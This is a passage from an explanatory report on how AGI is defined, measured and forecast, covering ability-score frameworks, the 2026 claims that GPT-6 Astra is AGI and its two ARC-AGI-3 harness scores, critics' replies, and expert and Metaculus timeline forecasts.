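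Hendrycks and colleagues have a demanding idea of a "well-educated adult". They say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which goes beyond having a degree. A good lawyer who has forgotten calculus and can't keep a beat would presumably score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues report no scores for people, so it is unclear what a typical graduate would get. Burnell and colleagues similarly complain that earlier proposals in general lack robust comparisons with human performance.

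Equal weighting is another choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Some alternatives would barely change GPT-5's total. Merging the two long-term memory domains would make it about 61%, and dropping speed would make it 60%. Giving weight to physical skill matters far more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory of human abilities but bases half the score on sensorimotor ability, so a system with full marks for everything else and no physical skill would get 50%.

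### Averaging the scores

A system that scores 100% in nine of the ten domains and 0% in the tenth has an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because a single zero makes the product zero. The choice of mean therefore determines whether a missing ability counts as a minor gap or total failure.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average is too generous because strength in one domain cannot make up for having no memory. He uses a family of averages that includes both of the above. For *n* scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, the formula is

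M<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>

M<sub>p</sub> is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p = −1. Of the three, low scores reduce the harmonic mean the most. Fourati calculates M<sub>p</sub> for values of p between −1 and 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, which is less than half of GPT-5's arithmetic mean.

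The stricter means have a fault of their own, which appears when the tenth score rises a little above zero.

| Tenth score (the other nine are 100%) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Raising the score in one domain from 0% to 1%, which could easily happen by luck, lifts the geometric mean by 63 points. GPT-5's actual scores are just as sensitive. Their strict geometric mean is 0% because GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage. Fourati reports 16% only because he replaces zeros with 0.000001 to keep the mean above zero. Using 0.01 would have given about 39%. He also notes that his 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because those scores measure the share of puzzles solved,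 while his figure is an average of ten abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the main problem. They give the example of a system that scores 90% in total but has no long-term storage, say that it would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Their definition of AGI requires 100% in every domain, which gives 100% on any mean, so the choice of mean does not affect whether a system qualifies. It does affect how far away AGI appears to be. A straight line through the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 reaches 100% early in 2029. On the strict geometric mean, both models score zero, so there is no progress to extrapolate.

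### Profiles without a total

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in March 2026 lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Testers would give the same tasks to a system and to a large sample of adults, under the same conditions. They would then report what percentage of people the system beats in each faculty, without combining the results into an overall score.

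No real system has such a profile yet. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with hypothetical systems, and say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Testers also still have to average within each faculty to combine results from many tasks into one score.

A human sample would at least show how people score on the same tests. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system would match a smaller share of people in all ten at once. For the same reason, requiring a machine to reach the median in every faculty would set a standard that most people don't meet. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median in all ten. They are related, so the real figure must be higher, but it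 would still be well below half.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists ask people to repeat strings of digits because, among people, the result correlates with other abilities. A simple computer program can repeat a million digits, but that doesn't show whether it can reason. In a chapter for the OECD on using human tests to measure AI, Ernest Davis warns that such tests can mislead because their designers wanted to tell people apart or judge whether a person was suited to something. The designers had little reason to test abilities that almost everyone has, and those may be the ones a machine lacks.

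A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Morris and colleagues say that tests from psychology could form part of a test for AGI, but only after someone has checked that they suit machines, since many may lack this validity. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues include reaction time, which reflects the nervous system in people but also depends on the hardware and the network connection in a chatbot. Burnell and colleagues therefore leave speed out of their list of faculties and would measure it separately.

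The list of abilities is also open to doubt, because its groups come from factor analysis of human test scores and machine abilities may group differently. Fourati defends his penalty for imbalance partly by observing that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage suggest that this pattern doesn't hold for machines.

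Hendrycks and colleagues answer parts of the objection. They recommend rephrasing questions and trying similar new ones, in case a model has memorised the answers. They define tasks instead of relying on fixed sets of questions, so that testers can use the best tests available. They also test many simple abilities directly, because success on a complex task can hide a weakness. For instance, a model that can hold a very long text in its working memory may seem to remember things it has never stored.

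These are good precautions, but they don't establish that a score means the same for a machine as for a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with using a list of abilities that wasn't drawn up to reach a verdict about AI. It objects that testers still choose how to adapt the tests to machines, what memory conditions to set and how to combine the scores.

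This freedom matters most when systems use tools. Suppose a chatbot saves notes about each user in a file and reads them before every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a workaround for a missing memory, just as they call a model's reliance on search a workaround for unreliable recall. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. The same chatbot could therefore fail a memory test under the first approach but pass under the second.

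The objection is strongest when someone uses a test score to predict untested abilities, as employers do when they hire a graduate because of a degree. It is much weaker when the result only describes what was tested. A system that cannot recall on Tuesday what a user told it on Monday has a real limitation, whatever the same test would show about a person. For the jobs a company wants done, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system on that work from start to finish and using the ability profile to explain where it fails.

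## Has AGI already been reached?

Prominent people have claimed since 2023 that AGI exists, and several more did so in 2026. They rarely mean the same thing by "AGI", and some gave no definition.

### The claims

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published an essay in the magazine *Noema* called "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They based this claim on the breadth of what language models could do. As Musser explains, the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, because a system that masters predicting the next word of any text must know enough about the world to attempt almost anything. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, since brain damage can destroy someone's speech but leave them able to play chess.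 The essay's claim requires almost no minimum level of performance, so the many mistakes of the 2023 chatbots don't refute it.

A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 set a higher standard. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks started from a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his colleagues concluded that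 current models had reached the lower two tiers, and that people are considered intelligent without having to reach the third.

They also answered common objections. They argued that a system that only responds to questions can be intelligent, as the Oracle of Delphi would have been if its answers were accurate. They added that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, and that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who reached it in a year.

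Philosophers who replied to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026) found these answers too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines AGI by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans. Counting only mental tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, would easily fix this. The chess example has a more serious fault. It shows that a slow learner can become as skilled as a fast one at a single game, but a general system has to cope with tasks it has not yet practised, and a slow learner is at a disadvantage in those.

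Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips on which OpenAI and many others train their models. In 2023, he described AGI as software that passes tests approximating normal human intelligence, and expected it within five years (HotNews.ro, *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit*, 2026). In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a different standard, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied. He then stressed that Fridman had not said the company must last (Jacobs, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO*, 2026). He had in mind an agent whose app succeeds briefly, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

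On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived", this time without defining the term. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* (2026) notes that Huang had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless, and that the post also advertised Nvidia's hardware.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful. He told reporters at Astra's launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* (2026) that when reporters pressed him, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he thought it did. OpenAI's launch page does not call Astra an AGI.

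Brockman had made a claim that was easier to check earlier in the year. According to R&D World, he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" and that he expected a system with uneven abilities that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Astra's results don't establish that it is such a system. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a workflow of several steps. That is more than double the 18.1% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but too low for a system that can do almost any such task, unless the benchmark is much harder than ordinary office work.

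### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, part of the research community that popularised the term, checked these announcements against the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, begins by noting that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test either.

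Some of the evidence comes from Astra's benchmark results. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra also scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The ARC Prize Foundation independently tested Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 games.

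The Society relies on earlier GPT models for two older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something that its designers cannot explain from its design. A language model may pass this test too easily. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, so even their dull outputs are hard to explain from the design.

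The Society acknowledges that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. The results it assembles cover reasoning, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work. They provide little evidence about how Astra would do on Wozniak's coffee test or the robot student test, both of which need a machine with a body. They also don't amount to Nilsson's employment test, which would require trying the system in a large share of human jobs. The list of proposals also includes the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which a machine must pass any test that examiners can build from the objects in a room, without knowing the test in advance.

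The Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped formalise and verify it. If the proof is correct, it is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but Astra is the system that Huang called AGI.

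### Two scores on one test

Astra's most quoted results come from ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same unfamiliar games. The harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its internal reasoning from one request to the next, so it could build on its earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes. The reasoning was kept in a form that outsiders cannot read, and the software condensed the record when it grew too long.

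| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, about $48,000 | 98.4%, about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8%, about $41,000 | 99.9%, about $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, about $26,000 | 98.6%, about $17,000 |

More effort cost less because Astra then needed fewer moves. It also raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness, but barely changed the score with the adapter. This suggests that Astra could work out the games well enough, and that its main difficulty under the Standard harness was keeping track of what it had worked out.

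Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) says its own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The adapter seems the better choice for comparing models with people, though, because human players do not forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It is unclear how much other models would gain from similar help. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that its own harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The company's figure is unverified, but if it holds up, much of the gap between the leading models on this test came from the software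 around them.

ARC Prize treats neither of Astra's scores as proof of AGI. Its definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, and the games test only a small sample of these. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) explains that the games are also closed and deterministic. Nothing outside the game matters, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Few jobs work this way. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the test measures adaptive efficiency and "fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but leaves out much else.

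### The denials

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang within hours that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed to ten tasks from a bet that he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. A panel of judges decides. In brief, the tasks are:

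- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies without inventing anything
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who may not be an expert
- turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check
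- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

Seven of these are things that competent people do, though no one person is likely to do all seven. The last three are beyond almost everyone. Brundage wins the bet only if AI does eight of the ten, which must include at least one achievement of prize-winning quality. Marcus and Brundage say that they drew the list from two sets of criteria, one for AGI and one for intelligence on a par with leading humans, so failing the test would not show that a system lacks general intelligence.

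Other critics ask for originality. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an "Einstein test" in February 2026. Researchers would train a system on nothing later than 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis also said that his definition of AGI had never changed and that it means a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. Since almost every human would fail the Einstein test, the test fits this definition only if "humans" means humanity at its best.

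Bach objects to how much data today's models need. His ideal system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from less reading, which again is more than anyone asks of people. LeCun has a related complaint, since he and his colleagues want to measure how quickly a system picks up new skills. Continual learning is a fairer demand, because every healthy adult is capable of it. A model can use notes or saved reasoning, as Astra did in the games, but ordinary use does not change the model itself, so even a very capable model has to reread its notes to do a job that an employee would remember.

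### Facts and standards

The two sides agree about more of the facts than their headlines suggest. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction to Astra, which was that it looked like "a genuine advance". Marcus was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. ARC Prize had described the same behaviour. Chen and his colleagues accept that the models of early 2026 invented facts, learned from far more data than people do and rarely acted unprompted, but they deny that any of this matters for general intelligence.

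One dispute about the facts is whether success on tests carries over to less tidy conditions. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus challenge the *Nature* comment on this point in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026). In an experiment on judging news sources, language models often gave the same ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. The rate of agreement alone would not have revealed this difference. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite studies from 2023 of how much work AI could do, which did not cover the models of 2026. They also cite an estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% to productivity over ten years, but that figure depends on how firms use AI as well as on its abilities.

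Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued on Daily Nous that behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence, an objection that no test result could settle. His example is a giant look-up table. Legg and Hutter would count it as intelligent if it did well enough, but Maudlin says that nobody would call it intelligent, however good its replies. He also thinks it reasonable to treat behaviour as stronger evidence of intelligence in a human than in a computer. The argument works against a strictly behavioural definition of intelligence. But when Maudlin cites language models as real examples of unintelligent systems with good outputs, he assumes that they are unintelligent, which he would need to show.

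Most of the remaining disagreement is about standards, and the same evidence gives different answers under each.

| Standard | Has a system met it? |
|---|---|
| Attempts almost any task in language (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, by 2023 |
| Does almost all the cognitive tasks a human can (*Nature* comment) | Disputed, mainly over which gaps to forgive |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy (OpenAI Charter) | Not shown |
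| Acquires any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Shown only for one family of games |
| Scores 100% on ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not by GPT-5, which scored 57% |
| Does eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Undecided until the end of 2027 at the latest |

### Why there is no verdict

A common explanation is that critics change the criteria whenever a machine meets them. The business consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of this in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026). Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which compares machines with a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten harder tasks. Forrester is right that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, but the dates don't support its accusation, because the bet is older than the definition and both are older than Astra.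 Marcus held two standards at once and used the one that better suited his argument.

ARC Prize did not change its definition of AGI, and it had said before Astra's launch that it would keep making new versions of its test. The case against it looks stronger at first because Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026) described ARC-AGI-3 that way in the spring, and by September Astra had nearly exhausted the test without persuading the foundation that AGI had arrived. Because the definition covers "any" human skill, no finite number of successes can confirm that a system meets it, although one failure can refute the claim.

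Those who announce AGI have changed their criteria at least as much. Huang's criterion was first passing tests and then founding a short-lived company, and later he gave none. Brockman replaced a standard about computer work with a "spiritual concept". Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse such people in general of having recently redefined AGI in economic terms. They are wrong that this is recent, since Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to industrial and military work, and Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005.

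A better explanation is that AGI never had an agreed boundary. In 2005 it hardly mattered whether the term meant wide-ranging conversation, paid work or rapid learning, because no machine was near any of them. Language models have since reached some of these well before others, so people can disagree about whether AGI has been reached without anyone having changed their definition. Chen and his colleagues also accept that the term is vague, and say that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

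AGI can have clear cases even if its boundary is vague. A system that could learn any desk job from a colleague as quickly as a new employee does, and remember it the next day, would satisfy most of the critics, though not Maudlin. Astra's published results do not show that it can do this.

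## What do forecasters predict when they give a date for AGI?

A forecast of AGI consists of a year and an event, but headlines usually give only the year. Median forecasts published in 2026 range from 2028 to 2098, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they are predicting different events.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers on this subject. In October 2023 it invited people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research to take part in one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 people took part, 15% of those invited. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, AI Impacts paid respondents and gave few hints about the topic beforehand. Fewer than 8% of respondents said they had thought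 extensively about when machines might become smarter than people.

The survey had two questions about machines that outperform people at everything. In one, 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, which is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, 774 people estimated when full automation of labour (FAOL) would arrive, which is when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both questions were asked to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, as it is for jurors, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

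The two targets sound nearly equivalent, but the answers have been more than fifty years apart in every round.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, about 10% of recipients answered, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its invitation list. The answers also predate all the models released in 2025 and 2026.

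The years in the table are less direct than they look, because each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years each would take. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

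Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so their combined forecast is 2047, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years ahead among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years ahead among those who were given years and asked for probabilities. Sarma and colleagues say that framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, slightly less than the 17-year gap in this survey.

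### Why are the two dates so far apart?

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but respondents put it decades after. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why. An earlier version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), called the gap a "framing effect". The published version calls it "differences" and says that respondents may not think of the two events as closely connected.

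The FAOL question explicitly told respondents to set adoption aside. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless suggest that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay. For HLMI, AI Impacts asked about every task, but Sarma and colleagues describe it as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That definition comes from an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). It would make a gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates natural, since carrying out most professions is much easier than carrying out all of them.

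Respondents may still have read "every task" loosely. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in 2018, found a median forecast of 25 years until AI could do 90% of the tasks that people are paid to do, and 50 years until it could do 99%. Someone who takes "every task" to mean nearly every task, but "all occupations" to mean literally all of them, could easily give dates decades apart.

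The FAOL question encouraged the literal reading. Before answering it, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too. The HLMI group had no such exercise. This difference seems the most plausible explanation for the gap. It also fits the gap's persistence, because the questions have stayed nearly identical since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts could test this explanation by giving half of the HLMI group the same exercise.

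Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption, such as a world war. This can explain some of the gap, but probably not much. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so its chance by 2037 must have been in between, perhaps 30%. The forecast gave FAOL only a 10% chance by 2037. For disruption alone to reduce 30% to 10%, respondents would have to think it two-thirds likely that something would halt progress within 14 years, which is far more pessimistic than their other answers.

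The curve-fitting may exaggerate the gap. The FAOL date of 2116 was 93 years away, but respondents who were asked about fixed periods usually gave no probability for anything more than 50 years ahead, so the later part of their curves is extrapolated. However, curve-fitting cannot explain the whole gap, because the 10% dates are also ten years apart and are well within the range respondents were asked about.

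AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so it is unlikely that one group was simply more optimistic than the other, and nobody had to reconcile the two answers. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think about. A journalist could correctly cite either 2047 or 2116 from the survey as the year by which researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything.

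### The answers about extinction

The same surveys are a common source for claims about how dangerous researchers think AI is. In 2023, respondents imagined that HLMI existed and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%, down from 48% in 2022.

Each respondent also answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Of those asked about this outcome resulting from AI advances in general, about 47% gave it at least a 10% chance. Of those asked about it resulting from people losing control of AI, 51% did, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the general one. The two questions went to different people and the difference is small enough to be chance, but it is another reason not to treat such figures as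 precise.

Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10% by December 2024. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Headlines often call the event extinction, although a permanent loss of human power would also count. Portfolio contrasts these results with the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible because someone can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

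Other groups give lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%.

### Metaculus and its written conditions

The website Metaculus scores its users' forecasts for accuracy, so its questions need conditions that someone can check, called resolution criteria. In its two well-known questions about AGI, users predict when a developer will publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions.

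For "weakly general AI", the system must:

- pass a text-based Turing test to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, part of a contest that has since ended
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun in an ambiguous sentence refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers
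- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

For the "first general AI system", it must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and sound and try to expose the machine
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and 90% on average
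- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview, on the first attempt

On 26 July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for the weaker system (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the stronger one (about 1,900).

Forecasters have to predict how people will apply these conditions as well as what machines will be able to do. Any model trained on much of the internet has probably read more than ten SAT papers, so it could answer every question correctly and still fail on a strict reading. The 2028 date therefore depends partly on how strictly Metaculus applies the conditions. In the stronger question, the knowledge test is unlikely to cause much delay, since leading models were already scoring in the high 80s by 2024. The robot and long conversation requirements probably explain most of the four years between the two medians.

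Neither question requires the system to do a job. A machine that could replace every office worker but could not assemble the Ferrari would not count as the "first general AI system", although it might well meet the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that the questions need checkable conditions, which narrow the target and so make the predicted dates earlier. That is plausible for the weaker question, but for the stronger one it depends on which definition of AGI is used for comparison, because many do not require a robot.

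According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Grace and colleagues cite a forecast of 2039 from 2023 and one of 2031 from 2025. The forecast therefore moved about two years later between 2025 and early 2026, and then slightly earlier again.

### A panel that will vote on it

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its definition of AGI is much more demanding. A system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the April and May 2026 survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

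Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who agrees with that 80%, and who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, gives it only a 40% chance overall of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). That person's overall chance reaches 50% at a later date, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

The event is also unusual because it happens when most of the panel agree that AGI exists. This avoids writing conditions that become outdated, but panellists then have to predict one another's opinions. The institute had trouble with a similar earlier question, which asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording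 after criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, recorded under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, whatever probability they gave to the scenario itself.

Although the experts give a late date for AGI, they expect AI to keep improving before then. The median expert expects that by 2030 AI will complete software tasks that take a person at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster expects this by 2028, and the public by 2037. The experts' median date for this milestone is about twenty years before their median date for a system that beats top professionals in every desk-based occupation.

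### From brain estimates to task lengths

Another way to date AGI is to build a model from measurable trends. The most influential early model was "biological anchors", which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. It was designed to date transformative AI rather than AGI, and it worked roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. A central estimate was 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.
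2. Use this to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Counting a brain's activity from birth to about the age of 30, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, gives 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Counting all the nervous systems in the course of evolution gives about 10<sup>41</sup>. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between.
3. Project falling hardware prices, better algorithms and rising budgets to find when a developer could afford each amount.
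4. Combine the results, weighted by how plausible each one seems.

The median was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues object that the link between matching a brain's computation and matching its intelligence is an assumption, and that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude. How much an error in these estimates matters depends on how fast computing grows. A requirement a thousand times larger than expected would take about ten more doublings to meet, which is a delay of 25 years if computing doubles every two and a half years but only a little over four if it grows fivefold a year. The computation used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, although no budget can grow that fast indefinitely.

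Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and others who put newer trends into such models got dates around 2030. Forecasters have since paid more attention to what AI systems can do. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it. From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that agents could complete at this rate doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued, agents would manage week-long projects by the late 2020s.

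The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this trend in its model. The first milestone it dates is an "automated coder", an AI that could do all the coding at a leading AI company. This is much narrower than AGI, since an automated coder could be useless as a lawyer. Outsiders also might not know that it existed. The model gives a later date for AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive work, and treats the automated coder as a step towards it.

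People easily lose track of which milestone a date refers to. Sarma and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. They discuss it as a date for AGI without specifying the milestone. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated that task lengths were doubling every four to four and a half months. A month later, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the models that matter most for the forecast are now the hardest to place on the trend.

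### Capability, deployment and effect

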